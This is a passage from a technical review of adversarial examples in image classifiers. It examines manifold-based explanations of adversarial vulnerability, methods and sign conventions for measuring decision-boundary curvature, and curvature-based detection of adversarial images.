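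Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also checked whether attacks leave the manifold at right angles. They trained networks to separate two concentric circles in spaces of increasing dimension and measured the angle between each adversarial change and the space of directions perpendicular to the circle. The angle was below 10 degrees for 88% of changes in codimension 1, 97% in codimension 10, 96% in codimension 100 and 93% in codimension 500.

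These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is also nearly perpendicular to a curve. By chance alone, the shares would be about 11%, 41%, 92% and more than 99.9%. Only the results for codimensions 1 and 10 are clearly above chance, and in codimension 1 the perpendicular direction leads straight to the other circle, so an attack on a good classifier would go that way too.

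### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) extended the idea from flat boundaries to the curved ones of deep networks. They propose that training has two phases. In the first, which is usually short, the boundary moves until it clings to the whole image manifold. In the second, the boundary develops shallow dimples that take it just below images of one class and just above images of the other, so that each training image is on the correct side.

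A network can classify images correctly with such shallow dimples if its scores change steeply perpendicular to the manifold, but then a short perpendicular step also changes the label. On this view, adversarial changes look like noise because they lead away from all natural images rather than towards those of another class. Adversarial training deepens the dimples, which requires sharper bends in the boundary and may reduce accuracy.

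Shamir and colleagues saw both phases when a two-layer network learned to label points on a line in a plane and on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. For CIFAR-10, they could only track the average distance from test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. This distance dropped during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. The drop fits the clinging phase, but the distance was already small before training, and the shape of the boundary can't be inferred from an average distance.

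They also compared attacks along the manifold with attacks perpendicular to it. To approximate the manifold, they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used only two classes. Attacks restricted to the manifold had to move the image 3.6 to 6.2 times as far as ordinary attacks, while attacks restricted to perpendicular directions had to move it only 1 to 3% farther than ordinary attacks.

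Here too, chance explains much of the result. If a network's gradient were unrelated to a manifold with $k$ of the $n$ dimensions, only a fraction $\sqrt{k/n}$ of the gradient's length would lie along the manifold. An attack confined to the manifold would then need $\sqrt{n/k}$ times the usual distance, as long as the network is close to linear. The table compares $\sqrt{n/k}$ with two measured ratios: the length of an ordinary adversarial change divided by the length of its component along the manifold, and the distance an attack needs along the manifold divided by the distance it ordinarily needs.

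| Dataset | Manifold dimensions | Change relative to its manifold component | Manifold distance relative to ordinary distance | Chance value of either ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

CIFAR-10 is the only dataset on which adversarial changes avoid the manifold more than random directions would. On MNIST they follow it about twice as closely as random directions would, which Shamir and colleagues attribute to how easily a linear classifier separates the digits. The 1 to 3% penalty for perpendicular attacks is about what we would expect by chance.

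The autoencoders' inaccuracy is a further weakness. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, while the ordinary attacks moved images by about 0.30 and 0.15. The mean squared errors reported for the same autoencoders imply smaller distances, roughly 0.55 and 3.9, but even these exceed the adversarial changes. The directions treated as "along the manifold" therefore come from a surface that is farther from the image than the decision boundary is.

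Chance-level sensitivity still needs an explanation. Moving an image perpendicular to the manifold brings it no closer to natural images of any other class, so an ideal classifier would hardly react. But these networks react about as strongly as if training had never distinguished perpendicular directions from the rest.

### What training leaves untouched

Melamed and colleagues proved that, in a simple case, training leaves a network's sensitivity to perpendicular directions entirely unchanged. They study a two-layer network

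$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(w_i \cdot x,\, 0)$$

whose sign gives the label. Each of its $m$ hidden units has a weight vector $w_i$ with random starting values of variance $1/d$. Training adjusts only these vectors and leaves the output weights $u_i$ fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. All the data lie in a flat subspace, with $\ell$ dimensions of the input space perpendicular to it.

Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to $w_i$. Since these inputs all lie in the subspace, training never changes the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to it, which keeps its random starting value. This part doesn't affect the output for training images or for any test image in the subspace, but an attacker can exploit it by moving an image out of the subspace.

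Their first theorem puts a lower bound on this sensitivity. At any input in the subspace where $k$ hidden units are active, the perpendicular part of the gradient has length at least $\sqrt{k\ell/(2md)}$, with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ over the starting weights. If half the units are active and half the dimensions are perpendicular to the data, the bound is about 0.35.

A steep gradient does not guarantee that the label will change after a longer step, so a second theorem proves that a perpendicular change can reverse the label. Its length is at most

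$$8\sqrt{2}\;|N(x)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where $k'$ is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current label. The same line of attack works for every input in the subspace, and only the length and sign of the step vary. For large $d$, the change is small compared with a typical input, provided that the network's output is small and that $k'/m$ and $\ell/d$ do not shrink.

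The second theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which allows at most eight hidden units at the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The constants are also large. With a quarter of the units active and opposed to the label, and 90% of the dimensions perpendicular to the data, the bound is about 48 times the network's output, while no CIFAR-10 image is longer than 55. The mechanism does not depend on these constants, but a proof for networks of practical size would need better ones. Melamed and colleagues also leave the case of curved manifolds open. On a curved manifold, a direction perpendicular to the data at one image may run along the data at another, so training can change the weights in that direction.

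The mechanism suggests two remedies. Smaller starting weights leave less random sensitivity in the perpendicular directions, and weight decay shrinks the perpendicular weights at every step, with no training image pushing them back up. Melamed and colleagues tested the first remedy on a three-layer network, using MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. Reducing the first layer's starting weights increased the distance to the boundary for perpendicular and unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect for attacks within the subspace.

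Weight decay has been less reliable on unmodified digits. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained small MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. No setting gave consistently higher accuracy as the attack grew stronger. The attack was weak and the networks were small, but the result counts against a simple reading of Tanay and Griffin's hypothesis, in which more regularisation reliably moves a network's boundary away from the data. Tanay and Griffin had warned that penalising weights helps only in layers that act directly on pixel values, and most layers of a deep network do not.

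### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Some adversarial examples lie on the data manifold itself. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues found such examples when they trained networks to separate two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, where the codimension is only 1. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out that the spheres were sparsely sampled, so the networks had not learned the manifold well.

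Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, compared the two kinds of adversarial example directly. They made a dataset by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating letters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew the manifold exactly. When they searched for the point on the manifold closest to an ordinary adversarial example, they almost always got the original image back. This is again close to what we would expect from a random change. With the font and letter fixed, the manifold has six dimensions, so only about 9% of the length of a random change to 784 pixel values would lie along it.

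They found on-manifold adversarial examples by changing the settings that generate an image instead of changing its pixels directly. For real images, they trained a generative model for each class to supply these settings. The new images had to keep their true label while fooling the classifier. These examples were harder to find and usually involved larger pixel changes, but the changes made visual sense, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

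As Stutz and colleagues increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors that an attacker has searched for. But the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed with test error unless the networks had been adversarially trained. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the average size of the change needed to fool a network did not depend on test error either.

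Boundary tilting can explain this difference, because a tilt along directions of low variance changes the distance to the boundary without changing accuracy. But the result fits poorly with the claim that overfitting causes the tilt, since adding training images should then have reduced the tilt along with the test error and made ordinary attacks harder. Melamed and colleagues' mechanism fits better, because training on new images from the same subspace leaves the weights perpendicular to it at their initial values.

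All of these comparisons use attacks to measure the distance to the boundary, so a long distance along the manifold may partly reflect a poor search. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) formally separates two questions: how much of the data manifold lies within a given distance of the boundary, and whether a particular attack can reach the boundary.

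## How is the curvature of a decision boundary measured?

Two decision boundaries can pass equally close to an image even though one is flat and the other bends sharply. Researchers distinguish them by measuring boundary curvature, which is how sharply a decision boundary bends at a point.

The curvature of a curve on paper at a given point is $1/R$, where $R$ is the radius of the circle that fits the curve most closely there. A circle of radius 2 has a curvature of 0.5 everywhere, and a straight line has a curvature of 0. The decision boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier is a 3,071-dimensional surface that can bend by a different amount in each direction. Cutting the surface with a plane gives a curve, whose curvature can be measured as above.

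### Curvature in one direction

Let $F = f_i - f_j$ be the lead of the correct class $i$ over a rival class $j$. It is positive at a correctly classified input and zero on the boundary. At a boundary point $z$, the gradient $\nabla F$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the input's side, where $F$ is positive. A unit vector $v$ is tangent to the boundary at $z$ if $v \cdot \nabla F = 0$.

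The plane through $z$ that contains $v$ and $\nabla F$ cuts the boundary in a curve that sets out along $v$. After a distance $t$, this curve has moved some distance $h$ off the straight line, with $h$ positive if the move is towards the input's side. Since $F$ is still zero on the curve, expanding it to second order gives

$$0 \approx h\,\|\nabla F\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,t^2\,v^\top H v,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $F$ at $z$. There is no first-order term in $t$ because $v$ is tangent. Solving for $h$ gives

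$$h \approx -\frac{t^2}{2}\cdot\frac{v^\top H v}{\|\nabla F\|}.$$

A circle of radius $R$ moves off its tangent line by about $t^2/(2R)$, so the last fraction is the curvature, apart from its sign. For a tangent direction of any length, the formula becomes

$$\kappa(v) = \frac{v^\top H v}{\|v\|^2\,\|\nabla F\|}.$$

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) uses this formula. When $F$ is positive at the input, a negative $\kappa$ means the boundary bends towards the input, and a positive $\kappa$ means it bends away. If an image sits at the centre of a ball of correct labels with radius $R$, the curvature is $-1/R$ in every direction. If the image lies outside a ball of wrong labels with radius $R$, the curvature is $+1/R$.

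The formula's value depends only on the boundary, not on which function $F$ defines it. Multiplying $F$ by 10 leaves the boundary in place and multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 10. Adding $F^2$ to $F$ also leaves the boundary near $z$ in place, but it adds $2\,\nabla F\,\nabla F^\top$ to the Hessian. That term acts only along the gradient, so $v^\top H v$ stays the same for every tangent $v$.

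The curvature at a boundary point can be positive in one direction and negative in another. For example, let $F(x) = x_3 + x_1^2 - 2x_2^2$ in three dimensions and take the origin as the boundary point. The gradient there is $(0, 0, 1)$ and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 2, −4 and 0, so the curvature is 2 along the first axis and −4 along the second. The boundary is a saddle. From an input slightly above the origin on the third axis, it curves away along the first axis and towards the input along the second.

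### Principal curvatures and the shape operator

In a space of $d$ dimensions, the boundary has a curvature in every tangent direction, but $d - 1$ numbers, the principal curvatures, describe them all. The first is the largest value of $\kappa(v)$ over all tangent directions $v$. The second is the largest value over directions perpendicular to the first principal direction, and so on. In any other direction $v$, the curvature is an average of the principal curvatures, each weighted by the squared cosine of the angle between $v$ and that principal direction. Halfway between the first two axes of the saddle, the curvature is $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-4) = -1$.

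Computing the principal curvatures requires removing the normal direction from the Hessian. Let $u = \nabla F/\|\nabla F\|$ be the unit normal. The matrix $P = I - uu^\top$ removes the part of any vector that lies along $u$, and the principal curvatures are eigenvalues of

$$G = \frac{P H P}{\|\nabla F\|}.$$

This matrix has $d$ eigenvalues, but the boundary has only $d - 1$ principal curvatures. The extra eigenvalue, whose eigenvector is $u$, is always zero. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) uses the same matrix and counts only $d - 1$ of its eigenvalues as curvatures. Fawzi and colleagues (2017) keep only the nonzero eigenvalues, a rule that would also discard any direction in which the boundary is exactly flat.

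Geometers often use the shape operator $S$ instead, which describes how the unit normal turns from point to point. For a tangent direction $v$, $Sv$ is minus the rate at which $u$ changes along $v$. If $v$ has length 1, this gives

$$v^\top S v = -\frac{v^\top H v}{\|\nabla F\|} = -\kappa(v).$$

So the shape operator is positive where the boundary bends towards the input, as long as the normal also points towards the input.

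The signs of published curvatures therefore need checking before they are compared. Fawzi and colleagues (2017) define $F$ as above, but their algorithm for detecting adversarial examples subtracts the scores in the opposite order. As a result, the average curvature near natural images is negative in their text and positive in their table of results. Paiton and colleagues say that positive curvature means the boundary bends towards the input. However, their formula uses one coordinate as a height above the others, and the sign of the curvature depends on whether that coordinate increases towards the input or away from it. Both groups report mostly negative curvature for undefended networks, but under their stated conventions the boundaries would bend in opposite directions. Poole and colleagues say that a surface with positive curvature bends towards the gradient, but their formula gives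 the opposite sign for a sphere.

If $z$ is the closest boundary point to an input at distance $r$, the boundary at $z$ cannot bend towards the input more sharply than a circle of radius $r$, or some other boundary point would be closer. In the saddle example, the origin is the closest point only for inputs at most 0.25 up the third axis. In the undefended CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues studied, the boundary is typically about 0.1 from an image. At that distance, no principal curvature at the closest point can be below −10, but positive ones can be arbitrarily large.

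### Estimating curvature in large networks

The Hessian has about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 23 billion for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, so researchers rarely compute it in full. Instead, they compute its products with vectors, $Hv$, each of which takes little more work than a gradient.

In 2017, Fawzi and colleagues used such products to estimate the average of the principal curvatures. They drew random directions $v$ of length 1 and averaged $v^\top G v$. This gives the sum of the principal curvatures divided by $d$ rather than $d - 1$, because the zero in the normal direction is counted too, but the difference is negligible for images. A larger drawback is that bends in opposite directions cancel, so a saddle with curvatures of 4 and −4 has an average of zero, the same as a plane.

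To save time on ImageNet, they also evaluated $G$ at the image instead of searching for the nearest boundary point. This measures the curvature of the surface on which $F$ has the same value as at the image. That curvature is similar to the boundary's only if the image is close to the boundary and the curvature changes little in between.

Paiton and colleagues also measure curvature within a chosen set of directions. If the rows of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the eigenvalues of $QSQ^\top$ give the curvature within the subspace those vectors span. These values always lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the full operator $S$, so measuring within a subspace can miss the boundary's sharpest bends but can't exaggerate them. The team measured curvature for 50 test images, with ten adversarial directions each. For a larger network, they used ten images and eight directions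 to reduce the computation.

### Balls and slices

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines curvature without a Hessian. For each boundary point, it takes the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and keeps the smaller of the two radii. The curvature of the whole boundary is 1 divided by the smallest of these radii over all boundary points. A plane has curvature 0, because the balls can be arbitrarily large, and a sphere of radius $R$ has curvature $1/R$.

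This measure also depends on how close different parts of the boundary are to each other. Suppose one class fills the slab between two parallel planes 2 units apart. Every principal curvature is zero, but no ball inside the slab has a radius above 1, so the curvature by this definition is 1. For a smooth boundary, the measure is at least as large as the largest principal curvature in absolute value. It is therefore useful in theorems that need a limit on how far the boundary can deviate from a plane, but it doesn't show which way the boundary bends. It is also hard to estimate in high dimensions, because a single sharp bend anywhere on the boundary can determine the value.

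In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues therefore looked at two-dimensional slices of the input space instead of estimating the ball radius. Each slice contained an image, its shortest adversarial change and a random direction. At the closest boundary point, the shortest change is perpendicular to the boundary, so the slice shows the true curvature in one tangent direction.

A slice that does not contain the normal exaggerates the curvature. If the normal makes an angle $\varphi$ with the slicing plane, repeating the earlier expansion gives

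$$\text{curvature in the slice} = \frac{\kappa(v)}{\cos\varphi}.$$

When the slicing plane is tilted 60 degrees from the boundary's normal, the boundary looks twice as curved as it is. If the plane is chosen at random in the space of CIFAR-10 images, the normal's projection onto it is only about 2.6% of the normal's length, so the boundary typically looks about 39 times as curved as it is.

Slices that do contain the normal can instead understate the curvature. Suppose a boundary has a curvature of 5 in ten principal directions and is flat in the other 3,061. The curvature in a random tangent direction then averages $50/3071$, or about 0.016, which is the curvature of a circle of radius 61. The boundary would look flat in nearly every random slice, even though it bends like a circle of radius 0.2 in each of the ten curved directions.

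Slices also show sharp corners where the regions of three classes meet. Even a linear classifier has these corners, although the boundary between any two of its classes is flat. Fawzi and colleagues therefore define curvature for one pair of classes at a time, and the Hessian formula does the same by using one class's lead over a single other class.

### Boundaries made of flat pieces

Most image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), and for these networks the Hessian formula fails. A ReLU network divides the input space into cells, and within each cell every score is linear, so $H$ and all the principal curvatures are zero. The boundary changes direction only at creases, where it crosses from one cell into the next, and the Hessian does not exist there. Under the ball definition, however, a single crease makes the curvature infinite, because no ball can touch the inside of it.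 Fawzi and colleagues assume a smooth boundary in their 2016 theorems, which excludes boundaries with creases.

A polygon with 1,000 equal sides, drawn inside a circle of radius 1, looks the same from a distance as the circle, which has a curvature of 1. But each side of the polygon has zero curvature, and each corner has infinite curvature by the ball definition. A useful measure should give the polygon a value near 1.

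One remedy is to measure how much the gradient changes over a step of finite length. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, approximate the product of a Hessian and a direction $v$ in this way. They apply the method to the training loss, but for $F$ it reads

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla F(x + \eta v) - \nabla F(x)}{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the step length. They prefer a finite step even when an exact Hessian is available, because an attack moves the input by a finite amount and tiny local kinks may not affect it. The result depends on the step, however. On the polygon, where each side is about 0.0063 long, a step of 0.1 crosses about 16 corners and gives a curvature near 1. A step of 0.0001 usually stays on one side and gives 0, but if it crosses a corner it gives about 63. Curvatures measured in this way are comparable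 only if the step lengths are similar.

Another remedy is to use smooth units. Poole and colleagues studied networks with random weights and S-shaped units, for which the second derivatives exist everywhere. Paiton and colleagues trained their networks from scratch with exponential linear units, which follow an exponential curve for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones. They found that the change hardly affected accuracy on ordinary or adversarial images. They describe these units as twice differentiable, though the second derivative jumps at zero. This causes little trouble in practice, because a unit's input is almost never exactly zero. A greater concern is that the measurements describe the smooth network, and a ReLU network of equal accuracy may have a boundary of a different shape.

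Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, measure the creases of a ReLU boundary directly. In each cell $r$ that the boundary passes through, it is part of a plane $\alpha_r \cdot x + \beta_r = 0$, where $\alpha_r$ is the gradient of $F$ in that cell. The angle $\theta$ between the pieces in neighbouring cells $r$ and $r'$ satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \frac{|\alpha_r \cdot \alpha_{r'}|}{\|\alpha_r\|\,\|\alpha_{r'}\|}.$$

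The angle depends only on the directions of the two gradients, not on their lengths or the offsets $\beta_r$, so a network's sensitivity to its input does not determine how sharply its boundary bends. Balestriero and colleagues also conclude that creases are sharper where fewer units are active. Suppose a two-layer network has perpendicular first-layer weight vectors, and $k$ active units contribute equally to the gradient. If another unit with a contribution of the same size switches on, the gradient turns by an angle whose tangent is $1/\sqrt{k}$. This angle is about 27 degrees for 4 units and 3 degrees for 400.

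Curvature depends on how far apart the creases are as well as on the angle of each one. The corners of the polygon each turn by only 0.36 degrees, or 0.0063 radians, but they are 0.0063 units apart, and dividing the angle by the distance gives the expected curvature of 1. The absolute value in the formula hides which way the boundary bends, and it turns an angle of 120 degrees into 60.

### Why loss curvature is a different quantity

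Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the Hessian of the training loss, not that of $F$. Its eigenvalues describe loss curvature, which is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the input moves. With two classes, the usual loss is $L = \log(1 + e^{-F})$. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class, differentiating twice gives

$$H_L = p(1-p)\,\nabla F\,\nabla F^\top - p\,H.$$

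The second term contains the curvature of the boundary, but the first is present even if $F$ is linear and the boundary is flat. Suppose that $F$ is linear with a gradient of length 10. At the boundary $p$ is one half, so the loss curvature along the gradient is $\tfrac14 \times 100 = 25$. Doubling every score leaves the boundary in place but raises the loss curvature to 100. At an image that the network classifies with 99.9% confidence, the original network's loss curvature is only about 0.1.

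In this two-class case, we can still compute the boundary's curvature from the loss. In a tangent direction the first term vanishes, and dividing $v^\top H_L v$ by the length of the loss gradient, $p\,\|\nabla F\|$, gives exactly $-\kappa(v)$. The sign changes because the loss rises as the lead falls. With ten classes, the loss depends on all the scores, so surfaces of constant loss no longer match the boundary between two classes.

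Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured loss curvature without removing the gradient direction or dividing by the gradient's length, and their results suggest that the first omission matters in practice. The average cosine of the angle between the direction of greatest loss curvature and the loss gradient was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after a short period of extra training on adversarial examples. Two random directions would give about 0.02. At a cosine of 0.90, 81% of the direction's squared length lies along the gradient, where boundary curvature is not defined.

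Lower loss curvature can therefore reflect a flatter boundary, a smaller gradient or a more confident network. Loss curvature is useful for studying how well a single gradient step predicts the loss, but it is not a reliable measure of the boundary's shape.

### The sphere test

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong. They tested the formulas on spheres, where the curvature is known. The function $F(x) = \|x\|^2$ is constant on a sphere of radius $r$, and every principal curvature there is $1/r$, up to sign. They computed the curvatures with each formula in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, with radii of 0.1, 1 and 10, and averaged the absolute errors over all eigenvalues.

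The errors they list for Poole and colleagues equal $1/(dr)$ in all nine cases. The formula itself explains why. The Hessian is $2I$ and the gradient has length $2r$, so

$$G = \frac{P\,(2I)\,P}{2r} = \frac{P}{r}.$$

This matrix has $d - 1$ eigenvalues equal to $1/r$, which are correct, and one zero that belongs to the normal direction. Poole and colleagues did not count that zero as a curvature, so their formula passes the test. Counting it would produce an error of $1/r$ for that eigenvalue, but the average over all $d$ eigenvalues would be off by only $1/(dr)$. This is a fraction $1/d$ of the true value, or 0.03% for a CIFAR-10 image.

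The other formula tested comes from Moosavi Dezfooli's doctoral thesis, *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (2019). Its projector is written as $I - \nabla F\,\nabla F^\top$, which is wrong because the gradient isn't divided by its length. Fawzi and colleagues printed the same expression in 2017. This matrix removes the normal direction only if the gradient has length 1. Otherwise, it multiplies the second derivative in the normal direction by $(1 - \|\nabla F\|^2)^2$, which is 9,801 for a gradient of length 10. It also rescales the terms that mix normal and tangent directions, so the eigenvalues of the projected Hessian are generally wrong. The entries that involve only tangent directions remain correct.

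But the errors listed for this formula are larger than the fault can explain. On a sphere of radius 1, the printed formula should give an average error of $8/d$. The listed values instead match the result of subtracting the scalar $\|\nabla F\|^2$ from every entry of the identity matrix.

| Dimensions | Listed error | Error of the printed formula | Error if one number is subtracted from every entry |
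|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 72 | 1.6 | 72 |
| 10 | 150 | 0.8 | 152 |

The other two radii also match if the listed values were truncated after two digits rather than rounded. The test code therefore probably computed the product of the gradient with itself as a number instead of a matrix, which is an easy mistake to make in numerical software. Whether the missing normalisation affects the networks' published curvatures depends on the code that produced them, and Paiton and colleagues say the earlier work may have computed the right values in its own setting.

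They also object to projecting the Hessian at all, and instead write the boundary as the graph of a function $g$, which gives the last coordinate in terms of the others. The two approaches agree. If the last axis points along $\nabla F$, the slopes of $g$ are zero at the boundary point, and the second derivatives of $g$ are the second derivatives of $F$ in the tangent directions divided by $-\|\nabla F\|$. Apart from the sign, these are the entries of the correctly normalised matrix $G$.

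For other choices of axes, the slopes of $g$ matter, and here the formula that Paiton and colleagues print appears to contain a slip. With subscripts for derivatives and $d$ for the last coordinate, differentiating $F(x, g(x)) = 0$ twice gives

$$g_{ab} = -\frac{1}{F_d}\Big[F_{ab} + F_{ad}\,g_b + F_{bd}\,g_a + F_{dd}\,g_a g_b\Big].$$

The printed version has $F_{bd}\,g_b$ instead of $F_{ad}\,g_b$. Exchanging $a$ and $b$ then changes the result, which cannot happen with second derivatives. The sphere test does not detect this error because all the mixed derivatives of $\|x\|^2$ are zero.

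The tilted ellipsoid $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2 + x_1x_3 = 5$ would reveal the error. At the point $(2, 1, -2)$, both slopes of $g$ equal 1. For $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the two mixed terms should add up to 1 in either order, but the printed formula gives 0 in one order and 2 in the other. The error may be only in the printed formula, since the team reports that its code also passed tests on other known functions. The error would also have no effect if the code first rotated the last axis onto the gradient, because the slopes that multiply the wrong term would then be zero.

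## Is the boundary flat or curved near real images?

In 2016, Poole and colleagues found that the decision boundary of a deep network with random weights can bend exponentially more sharply as the network gets deeper. A year later, Fawzi and colleagues measured trained networks and found the boundary almost flat in most directions near real images. Both results can be true, because a surface with 3,071 principal curvatures can be flat in nearly all directions and bend sharply in the rest.

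### Random networks

Poole and colleagues studied untrained networks. Every weight is an independent Gaussian random number with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of units in the layer before, and every bias has variance $\sigma_b^2$. The theory assumes very wide layers, where random differences between units average out. Each layer then multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by a predictable factor,

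$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(h)^2\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the function that each unit applies to its input $h$. If $\chi$ is below 1, nearby inputs move together as they pass through the network. If it is above 1, they move apart, and Poole and colleagues call the network chaotic.

The boundary is a flat plane in the final layer of such a classifier, because that layer is linear, but it is curved in the input space. Stretching may explain why the curvature grows with depth. The simulations used $\sigma_w = 4$ and $\sigma_b = 0.3$ unless stated otherwise, which makes $\chi$ about 2.4. One layer then moves nearby inputs about 1.5 times as far apart, and ten layers move them about 75 times as far apart. A gentle bend in a deep layer therefore corresponds to a much smaller and sharper bend in the input space.

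Poole and colleagues derived equations for how a curve stretches and bends as it passes through the layers, but they computed the curvature of the boundary numerically. In networks with 1,000 units per layer and an S-shaped activation function (tanh), they adjusted random inputs until they lay on the boundary. The four largest and four smallest principal curvatures all grew exponentially with depth.

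Poole and colleagues' result depends on random weights in the chaotic range, and the inputs were not images. They offered random networks as a baseline for judging what training changes. Their result also concerns only the extremes of the curvature profile, so it is consistent with a boundary that is nearly flat in most directions.

### A few curved directions

Fawzi and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, LeNet and Network in Network (NiN), on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 validation images, they used an attack to find the closest boundary point and computed all the principal curvatures there. They then averaged the curvature profiles across images. In both networks, most principal curvatures were close to zero. A few were clearly positive or negative, with a bias towards negative values. *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and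 colleagues, 2018) reports the same bias with other images and networks, and on ImageNet.

Their detection algorithm reverses the order of the scores and treats a negative average curvature as normal for an unaltered image. A negative value here therefore means the boundary bends away from the image, so the wrong region bulges towards it. This fits the earlier finding by Warren He and colleagues that small steps in nearly every direction from a minimal adversarial example restore the original label.

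Part of the bias may come from the choice of boundary point. The point on an uneven boundary closest to an image tends to lie on a bulge that curves away from the image, just as the ground closest to a low-flying bird is more likely to be a hilltop than a valley floor. Paiton and colleagues found smaller average curvatures where the boundary separates two test images than where it separates an image from an adversarial example, as expected if this explanation is right.

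### Directions that many images share

The boundary curves in some of the same directions near different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions at 100 training images and extracted the directions they had most in common. At boundary points near 1,000 unseen images, LeNet's boundary curved much more sharply along the leading shared directions than along random ones. The leading directions look like small striped patches, each confined to one part of the image.

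The first 200 shared directions span a 200-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional input space. Fawzi and colleagues measured how much of the length of various changes lies inside this subspace.

| Change to the image | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Gradient of the image, which approximates a small shift | 0.22 | 0.24 |

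The random value is what would be expected by chance, since $\sqrt{200/3072}$ is 0.255. The subspace contains 41% of the squared length of an adversarial change computed for LeNet, but only 6.5% for a random change. It contains about 1% for the difference between two images, so the network is most sensitive to directions in which images hardly differ.

A noise test gave a similar result. When Fawzi and colleagues added noise to validation images, LeNet misclassified far more of them if the noise was inside the shared subspace than if it was perpendicular to it.

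This noise test is weaker evidence of curvature than it seems, because a flat boundary would produce a similar difference. With a flat boundary, the effect of noise depends on how far it moves the image along the shortest adversarial change. Noise inside the subspace typically moves the image in that direction by $0.64/\sqrt{200}$, or 4.5%, of the noise's length, while noise outside moves it by $0.77/\sqrt{2872}$, or 1.4%. Noise inside the subspace would therefore be about three times as effective even if the boundary were flat.

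Adversarial and curved directions could also overlap without curvature causing vulnerability. Suppose a network's scores depend on only 200 directions of its input. Every adversarial direction and every curved direction must then lie among those 200, however gentle the curvature is. Real networks do not ignore any direction completely, but they are much more sensitive to some than to others. Fawzi and colleagues therefore have good evidence that sensitivity and curvature occur together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other.

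### Detecting adversarial examples by curvature

The smallest change that makes an image adversarial moves it just across the decision boundary. If the boundary bends away from the original image, it bends towards the altered one, so the average curvature has opposite signs for the two images. On CIFAR-10, the curvature had the expected sign for 97% of original images and 96% of altered ones with LeNet, and for 94% and 93% with NiN.

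Fawzi and colleagues used this to build a detector. It estimates the average curvature from random directions, averages it over all other classes, and flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold. The detector needs no training on adversarial examples. It can also estimate the original label by choosing the class whose boundary bends most sharply towards the image.

The detector was tested on three ImageNet networks, using adversarial examples made with DeepFool. On GoogLeNet, it was more than 95% accurate with the best threshold. It recovered the correct label for 92% of altered images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19.

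DeepFool stops almost as soon as the label changes, which makes its adversarial examples easier for this detector to catch. When Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the changes to GoogLeNet's images by 2 and by 5, detection became less accurate because the altered images lay farther past the boundary. They reported no test against an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could overshoot the boundary on purpose, or search for adversarial examples with a normal average curvature. Warren He and colleagues tested another defense, a majority vote over noisy copies, and it failed almost completely once the attack moved deeper into the wrong region.

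### A dissenting measurement

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, concluded that boundaries are "far from linear". They trained a 12-layer network with smooth units to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, and found boundary points by solving for the closest input where the two classes tie. They drew straight lines between pairs of these points. If the boundary were flat, the classes would tie all along each line, but the scores moved well away from a tie.

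They also tested the usual estimate of boundary distance, which divides the current class's lead by the length of that lead's gradient. The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images very close to the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some images farther away.

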